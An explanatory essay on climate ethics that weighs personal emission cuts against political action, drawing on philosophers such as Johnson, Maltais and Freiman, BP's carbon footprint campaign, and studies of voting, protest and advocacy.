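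The Dutch court's worry about excuses also makes most sense where a court can hold each party to its share. There are only about 200 states, and rejecting the excuse makes it more likely that they will all do their part. If the commuter gives up the same excuse, billions of other people can keep using it. The court's point about the carbon budget does apply to her, because staying at home leaves room for another nine kilograms of carbon dioxide. But she can conclude from it only that her drive uses some of the budget, not how much she may use.

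## Should a person change their own conduct or work for political change?

The commuter knows that her drive uses up some of the carbon budget, but nobody has told her what her share is. Several philosophers think her main duty is to help bring about rules that would set everyone's share. On their view, leaving her car at home is secondary, or even optional.

Johnson argues for this view using the overgrazed pasture. A herder who removes a sheep leaves more grass for a greedier neighbour, who can cancel out her sacrifice by adding one. If she calls a meeting instead, her neighbours may leave the work to her, but they gain nothing by undoing it. She can also say far more at a meeting than by quietly grazing fewer animals, because she can explain the danger, propose limits and suggest how to catch cheats. Johnson therefore thinks the herder's first duty is to work for an agreement, and that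 she has to limit her own herd once there is one. Johnson calls the duty to work for an agreement an imperfect duty, Kant's term for a duty that doesn't specify exactly how much time and effort a person must give.

Kahn (2014), in *The Tragedy of the Commons as an essentially aggregative harm*, bases the duty to organise on the duty to take reasonable precautions, which applies to people who would otherwise contribute to the harm. Johnson bases it on everyone's general duty to promote the common good. The commuter can less easily dismiss Kahn's version as a call for charity, because it concerns harm she is helping to cause.

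Johnson also argues that people prefer to start with their own habits because it demands less of them. Someone who turns down her heating decides for herself how much to do, and nobody pesters her to do more. If she joins a campaign, other people will ask for her evenings and her money, and she may see no progress for years. Personal restraint can therefore become a comfortable substitute for more useful political work.

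### Is a vote any less futile than a bus ride?

Sinnott-Armstrong says it is better to enjoy your Sunday drive while campaigning to make such drives illegal. Freiman (2023), in *Is It All For Nothing?*, replies that if futility excuses people from cutting their emissions, it also excuses them from politics. The average American voter has about a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding a presidential election, and a climate march would probably be just as effective with one fewer marcher. Freiman takes no position on whether futility excuses people from either.

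Mark Budolfson tried to separate the duty to work for political change from the duty to change one's own conduct with a story about a stampede that is trampling innocent people. Any runner who stops will be killed, but each holds a button, and if more than half of them press it, the stampede will end safely. The runners seem to have a duty to press the button but not to stop running. Freiman objects that pressing a button takes a second, whereas voting well takes hours of study, and asks whether anybody would have to spend a whole Saturday pressing a button that had a 1 in 60 million chance of working. Another weakness of the story is that the runners are allowed to keep running because stopping would kill them, whereas a person can skip a Sunday drive without risking death.

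But a vote and a drive can both have tiny chances of mattering without being equally futile. Suppose that electing one candidate instead of the other would cut emissions by a billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in total, about a fifth of what the United States emits in a year. The expected effect of one vote is then

1,000,000,000 tonnes ÷ 60,000,000 ≈ 17 tonnes.

The vote prevents about the same emissions as skipping 1,850 drives that each burn a gallon of petrol. At the US Environmental Protection Agency's figure of $190 of damage per tonne, the vote prevents about $3,200 of damage, compared with $1.70 for skipping one drive.

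The voter also has to choose the right candidate. If she is wrong, her vote does as much harm as a correct vote does good, so its value depends on how sure she can reasonably be:

| Chance that she has picked the better candidate | Expected value of her vote |
|---|---|
| 50% | $0 |
| 60% | $640 |
| 90% | $2,560 |

Freiman is right that an uninformed vote may be worthless. But if a few evenings of reading raise a voter's chance of being right from 60 to 90 per cent, the reading is worth about $1,900 to other people, so it is a good use of her time.

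The billion tonnes is only an assumption. Presidents often fail to get their policies passed, and later governments undo them. In 2025 Congress cut short many of the clean energy tax credits it had introduced three years earlier. Even if the real figure were only a tenth of a billion tonnes, the vote would still be worth about 185 drives. But a vote in a state where one party always wins by a wide margin could be worth less than one drive.

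Sinnott-Armstrong can't use this calculation to defend his view, because he can't consistently count a tiny chance of deciding an election while ignoring a tiny chance of doing climate harm. Someone who counts both has a reason to vote and a reason to skip the drive, and the reason to vote is often much stronger. That person can therefore put politics first, but doing so doesn't justify the drive.

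Protests are harder to assess, but one study suggests an extra marcher can matter. Andreas Madestam and colleagues examined the rallies that the Tea Party, a conservative American movement, held on the same day in April 2009. Rain kept people away in some places, which allowed the researchers to compare areas that differed mainly in turnout. They estimated that each additional protester led to more than one extra Republican vote the following year. Each extra person may make more difference to a new movement holding its first big rallies than to an established one.

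### At least vote green

Maltais (2013), in *Radically Non-Ideal Climate Politics and the Obligation to at Least Vote Green*, accepts that one person's political efforts will probably achieve very little, and concludes that people aren't obliged to do much politically. Maltais thinks governments are unlikely to make deep emissions cuts in time, so it would be unreasonable to require everyone to spend years campaigning or make burdensome changes to their lives. It is reasonable to require them to vote for the parties with the best climate policies, however, because voting is a small burden. It takes an hour, and the voter will have to pay higher taxes or drive less only if those parties win and everyone else has to do the same.

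Maltais argues that a tonne emitted today uses up as much of a safe carbon budget as a tonne emitted after governments start enforcing one. Someone who supports a budget and expects it to come is therefore acting unfairly if she emits all she can before then, since other people will have to make do with what is left. But Maltais thinks this complaint applies only if governments are reasonably likely to impose a budget, because if they never do, nobody has taken an unfair share of it.

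The last step is hard to accept because each further tonne of emissions adds to the warming even if the world misses its target. Maltais also asks less of people the worse their governments behave. If everybody expects failure and does no more than vote, that expectation helps cause the failure.

Maltais allows that people should make cuts that require little or no sacrifice, but leaves open how to decide what counts as little. Taking a bus that adds ten minutes to a trip might qualify. Maltais also says that citizens of powerful democracies and people who can influence policy have special responsibilities. Voting alone would hardly be enough for a minister's adviser, for example.

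Freiman and Maltais disagree about how much effort it takes to vote well. Maltais thinks information about climate change is easy to find and that ignorance is often self-serving. Freiman points to a 2009 poll in which more Americans thought cap-and-trade was about regulating Wall Street than thought it was about emissions. Both may be right, since it is easier to find out which party takes climate change seriously than to work out whether its policies would succeed.

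### BP and the carbon footprint

Some critics think attention to personal conduct is a diversion that oil companies encouraged. Their main example is the *carbon footprint*, the total greenhouse gas emissions that a person's way of life causes.

The idea of a carbon footprint grew out of the broader "ecological footprint", which the academics William Rees and Mathis Wackernagel developed in Canada in the early 1990s to compare what people take from nature with what nature can renew. In 2000 the oil company BP began a $200 million campaign to present itself as moving "beyond petroleum". Clayton's *Are You a Climate Culprit?* describes how BP's advertising agency, Ogilvy & Mather, came up with the idea of promoting a calculator for personal emissions. One television advertisement showed passers-by struggling to answer when asked the size of their carbon footprint.

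Geoffrey Supran, who studies the industry's advertising, says BP reported on its website that almost a quarter of a million people used the calculator in its first year. He told WBUR's *How Big Oil helped push the idea of a 'carbon footprint'* (2023) that the phrase "carbon footprint" was uncommon before BP's main campaign of 2004 to 2006. It was Oxford's UK word of the year in 2007.

The Phrase Finder quotes a BBC food magazine that wrote of a "carbon 'footprint'" in April 1999, which is evidence against the occasional claim that BP invented the phrase. BP denies even having popularised the idea, and says that charities, governments and news organisations had already done so. But BP probably played an important part, given the timing and size of its campaign.

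BP's aim is less clear. Supran sees the campaign as part of a long tradition in which makers of harmful products, such as tobacco companies, emphasise their customers' responsibility. But he admits that researchers haven't found internal documents setting out such a strategy. A former account executive on the campaign told Clayton that it was meant to get people talking about how BP was confronting climate change. BP may therefore have cared more about looking green than about making motorists feel guilty. Either way, the company put only 2.3 per cent of its capital spending into low-carbon projects between 2010 and 2018, and in 2025 it announced it would spend more on oil and gas and less on renewables.

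The measure is still useful despite its dubious origin, since a calculator can show someone that one long flight matters more than a year of careful recycling. It can also show how little of her footprint she controls. Supran mentions an MIT study which found that even a homeless American has a footprint of about 8.5 tonnes a year. Much of that comes from shared services such as roads, hospitals and the courts, which a person can't make cleaner by shopping differently.

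### Do green habits weaken support for green laws?

If personal conduct is a diversion, people who think about their own green habits should become less interested in policy. In 2017 Seth Werfel tested this in survey experiments with more than 14,000 people in Japan, where many households had saved energy after the Fukushima nuclear disaster. Randomly chosen participants first reported which energy-saving steps they had taken. They were less likely than the others to support a higher tax on carbon emissions, and the effect was larger among those who had taken more steps.

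Reporting their efforts also seemed to make participants see individual action as more important relative to government regulation, and the issue as less important. This resembles the self-satisfaction that Kawall calls complacency. But the experiment tested only the effect of reminding people of their habits, so it does not show whether the habits themselves have this effect.

David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein found something similar in 2019. In six experiments, they asked participants about a carbon tax, either by itself or alongside a plan to enrol households in green electricity unless they opted out. Support for the tax was lower when this easier option was available, but the effect disappeared when the researchers told people how little the plan would achieve. People apparently supported the tax less because they hoped to solve the problem without paying much.

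The wider evidence is less worrying. Alexander Maki and colleagues (2019) combined 22 studies of whether encouraging one green behaviour affects others. On average, people became slightly more likely to say they would do other green things, but what they did and which policies they supported changed little or not at all. Surveys also find that the same people often take both personal and political action. In Maine, for example, people who did more for the environment in everyday life were also more willing to accept wind power. Such surveys can't show that one causes the other, since both may come from caring about the environment.

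In a 2025 experiment, Danielle Goldwert and colleagues taught Americans which lifestyle changes cut emissions most. Participants became more willing to commit to the most effective changes, but less willing to commit to collective action such as voting or marching. In a separate experiment with more than 31,000 Americans, the group tested 17 ways of encouraging climate advocacy. One of the most effective was telling people both that collective action works and that taking part can feel good.

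These were mostly short surveys, so they can't show whether twenty years of taking the bus makes someone less likely to work for political change. They do suggest that campaigners should avoid implying that small changes at home will be enough.

### Practising what you preach

Johnson gives three reasons to cut one's own emissions even though politics comes first. It can make people feel better and so help them keep campaigning. It can also be a kind of pioneering, since someone who lives without a car learns where her town needs buses. Finally, people may not listen to an advocate who ignores her own advice.

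There is good evidence that advocates' own conduct affects support for the policies they recommend. In 2019 Shahzeen Attari, David Krantz and Elke Weber reported experiments in which people read about climate communicators with large or small carbon footprints. A large footprint greatly damaged a communicator's credibility. It also made people less willing to save energy themselves and less supportive of the communicator's policies. Most of the damage to credibility disappeared if the communicator had since cut their emissions.

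Gordon Kraft-Todd and colleagues found a similar pattern outside the laboratory, in a campaign in 58 Connecticut towns where local volunteers encouraged their neighbours to buy solar panels. Volunteers who had installed panels through the programme recruited about 63 per cent more households than those who hadn't. The researchers didn't randomly assign who would install panels, so the volunteers who did may have been keener and tried harder. But follow-up experiments supported the idea that people trust advocates who have made the choice they recommend.

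Neither study shows that a campaigner has to live austerely. Someone known for her views has more reason to worry about her footprint than a campaign's accountant does, because more people will judge the cause by her conduct.

### Making demands on one another

People also influence one another through praise and criticism. In *Don't Join the Joyride*, Skjerve and Lavik (2019) distinguish two ideas of moral obligation. A person has an *autonomous* obligation to follow a norm if she has a sufficient moral reason to act on it. She has a *heteronomous* obligation if her community has a sufficient moral reason to enforce the norm through praise, criticism or shame.

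The inefficacy argument is a problem only for the first kind. A community deciding whether to discourage Sunday drives for fun has to consider all such drives, which together do serious harm. Skjerve and Lavik think a duty to vote works the same way. One vote hardly ever matters, but many people feel that a good citizen votes, and a democracy is better off if they do.

Skjerve and Lavik argue that personal norms help make political change possible, and they use corruption as an example. If everyone in a country takes bribes, each official can say that refusing one would change nothing. Laws are very hard to enforce there, because the police and judges may also take bribes. Countries with little corruption have both laws against it and citizens who would be ashamed to offer a bribe. Skjerve and Lavik add that norms can change quickly, as happened when the Me Too movement led people to condemn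 behaviour they had long tolerated.

Sinnott-Armstrong concedes that we may be justified in condemning wasteful driving in general, that people who regularly drive this way should perhaps feel ashamed, and that we might bring up children to feel the same. But he denies that any one driver has a moral obligation to stop.

It seems unfair to shame a driver who has done nothing wrong. Skjerve and Lavik face the same difficulty whenever someone has a heteronomous obligation but not an autonomous one. Fairness could give the driver an obligation of her own, but only after other people have accepted the norm and started following it. The inefficacy problem also arises again for those who have to establish the norm, since one disapproving remark about a neighbour's weekend flight is unlikely to change how a country travels.

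Pressure can also backfire. Katrin Schmelz and Samuel Bowles surveyed more than 3,000 Germans about climate policies that would restrict everyday behaviour, such as how people heat their homes or use their cars. They reported at the start of 2026 that some people who were willing to change voluntarily resented being forced to. The survey was about laws rather than moral pressure from other people, but people probably dislike both for similar reasons. The finding is also a problem for those who want to rely on politics alone, because a badly designed law may weaken the goodwill it depends on.

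### What people wrongly believe about everyone else

A norm is easier to establish if most people already support it, and on climate change they apparently do. Peter Andre and colleagues (2024) analysed a survey of nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries. Sixty-nine per cent said they would give 1 per cent of their income every month to fight global warming, and 89 per cent wanted their government to do more. But on average, respondents guessed that only 43 per cent of their compatriots would give the money.

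Promising money in a survey is easier than paying it, so 69 per cent probably overstates how many people would pay. The error in people's guesses still matters, because they were guessing how others would answer the survey. Many people who would do their part if others did may be holding back because they wrongly think their willingness is unusual.

One obvious remedy is to correct people's mistaken beliefs about others. In an earlier study of about 8,000 Americans, the same researchers found that this made people more willing to donate to a climate charity and support climate policies. In a larger international study, Sandra Geiger and colleagues (2025) found that people in all 11 countries underestimated how many others held pro-climate views, by between 7.5 and 20.8 percentage points. Telling them the real figures had almost no effect, though it may have made them slightly more willing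 to speak up.

Perhaps people need to see others act, as the neighbours of the solar volunteers did. If so, that is a reason to make personal changes visible and talk about them. A commuter who takes the bus saves nine kilograms of carbon dioxide. If she also tells her colleagues why she takes it, some of them may learn that they aren't the only ones who care.

### A constitutional convention for the future

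Voters and protesters usually put pressure on existing institutions. Gardiner thinks the most important institution, one with the power to protect later generations, does not yet exist. In 2014 he called for a *global constitutional convention*, a meeting of representatives who would design such institutions. The convention would need considerable independence from governments that benefit from ignoring the future, but it would also have to respect their legitimate concerns.

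Independence matters because governments can easily abolish offices that inconvenience them. Israel's parliament created a commissioner for future generations in 2001 and let the post lapse after one term. Hungary appointed an ombudsman in 2008, but the office lost its independent status four years later. Wales has had a commissioner since 2016. The commissioner can advise public bodies and review their decisions but can't overrule them.

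A single citizen can't summon a global convention, but she could ask candidates whether they would support a permanent body to examine how new laws would affect people in 50 or 100 years. She could also join an organisation that campaigns for such a body, or help to run a citizens' assembly, in which people chosen by lottery study a problem and make recommendations. In 2021 organisers held a global assembly of this kind, with 100 members, before the climate summit in Glasgow. It had no power over governments, but it showed that such a meeting was possible.

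Governments that refuse to cut emissions might also refuse to give power to a body that would make them do so, just as Gardiner expects them to refuse to geoengineer fairly. The pool experiment offers only limited hope, because the experimenters provided the binding vote, whereas a convention would have to create one.

The legal scholar Stephen Humphreys objected in 2022 that talk of future generations can distract from people who are already suffering, especially in poorer countries. This is a fair warning about priorities, though cutting emissions helps both groups. A convention would also consist entirely of living people, who might claim to speak for future generations while protecting their own interests.

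It might be easier to get agreement on a body that dealt only with the worst threats, such as a climate catastrophe. Gardiner rejected such a limited body in 2022 because a generation could avoid every catastrophe and still squander what it inherited. He is right that this would leave a gap, but a citizen who could help establish the narrower body would have little reason to hold out for the broader one. The Declaration on Future Generations that United Nations members adopted in 2024 isn't legally binding, so even the narrower body would be a considerable advance.

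### When success looks unlikely

Some people conclude that nothing they do is worth the trouble. In *Climate Change: Against Despair* (2014), the political philosopher Catriona McKinnon treats despair as a loss of hope and argues that the usual grounds for it are bad. We can hope for something as long as we want it and it is possible. Someone who says "I can't make a difference" often means only that she is very unlikely to make one, but an unlikely success is still possible.

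McKinnon is persuasive on this point, but permission to hope doesn't determine how much effort a person should make. A person may hope to win the lottery without having any reason to buy a ticket. Maltais can therefore agree with McKinnon that success is possible and still think the odds are too low for people to be required to make great sacrifices. McKinnon also makes the more practical point that people who keep hoping are more likely to act effectively.

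A campaigner can do some good even if warming exceeds 2°C, because 2.3°C would be much better than 3°C. If she counts only staying below 2°C as success, she may reasonably think she will fail.

According to Current Affairs' *The World Needs Many New Climate Activists Right Now* (2023), Henry Shue compares this generation's duty to that of the people who had to stop fascism in the Second World War. They hadn't chosen to be born at such a time, and they couldn't be sure of winning. The comparison also supports the view that people should work for political change, since most of them fought in organised armies rather than alone.

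### Too many good causes

Climate change is one of several problems the commuter could help with. She could also campaign against factory farming, boycott clothes from dangerous factories and give more money to fight malaria. In *Catastrophe Ethics* (2024), the bioethicist Travis Rieder argues that we have many moral reasons that aren't strict duties, and that each of us has some freedom to decide which to act on, given our circumstances and values. He rejects the ideal of purity, because everyone inevitably contributes to some harms, and he also rejects the nihilist view that individual choices don't matter.

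This is a humane answer, and it explains why a nurse who works nights and looks after her mother needn't feel guilty about missing a climate march. But it is also easy to abuse. A rich man could choose recycling as his cause because it takes him no effort, then excuse himself from everything else. Young's questions about power, privilege, interest and collective ability can help prevent this, because they direct people to the causes where they have most to offer. We can also ask what he does with the time he saves, since a person who is free to choose between causes still has to choose at least one.

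### "I don't have the means"

Lack of means is sometimes a complete excuse. A carer with no bus service has to drive to her patients, and a tenant can't replace her landlord's boiler. Danger can excuse people too. Johnson imagines villagers who each throw one pebble onto a pile that is slowly crushing an innocent man. If a dictator would imprison or kill anyone who refused, Johnson would admire those who refused but tend to excuse those who didn't. But throwing the pebble is wrong if a villager could refuse without losing anything.

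Other cases only look similar:

- *She lacks one means but has others.* A foreign resident who can't vote in national elections can still speak at a council meeting.
- *She hasn't checked.* An employee may say she has no influence over her company's travel policy when she has never asked who writes it.
- *She could get the means cheaply.* A voter who doesn't know where the parties stand on climate change can find out in an evening.
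- *She has spent the means on something less important.* A man who has just bought a second sports car can't plead that he is unable to afford insulation.

We can also ask what someone would do if the obstacle disappeared. Suppose the council starts a bus service that would get the commuter to work as quickly as her car, for less money. If she keeps driving, the lack of a bus was probably never her real reason for driving.

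Even a genuine excuse covers only what a person cannot do. A commuter whose town has no bus may have to drive to work, but she can still go to a council meeting and ask for a bus.
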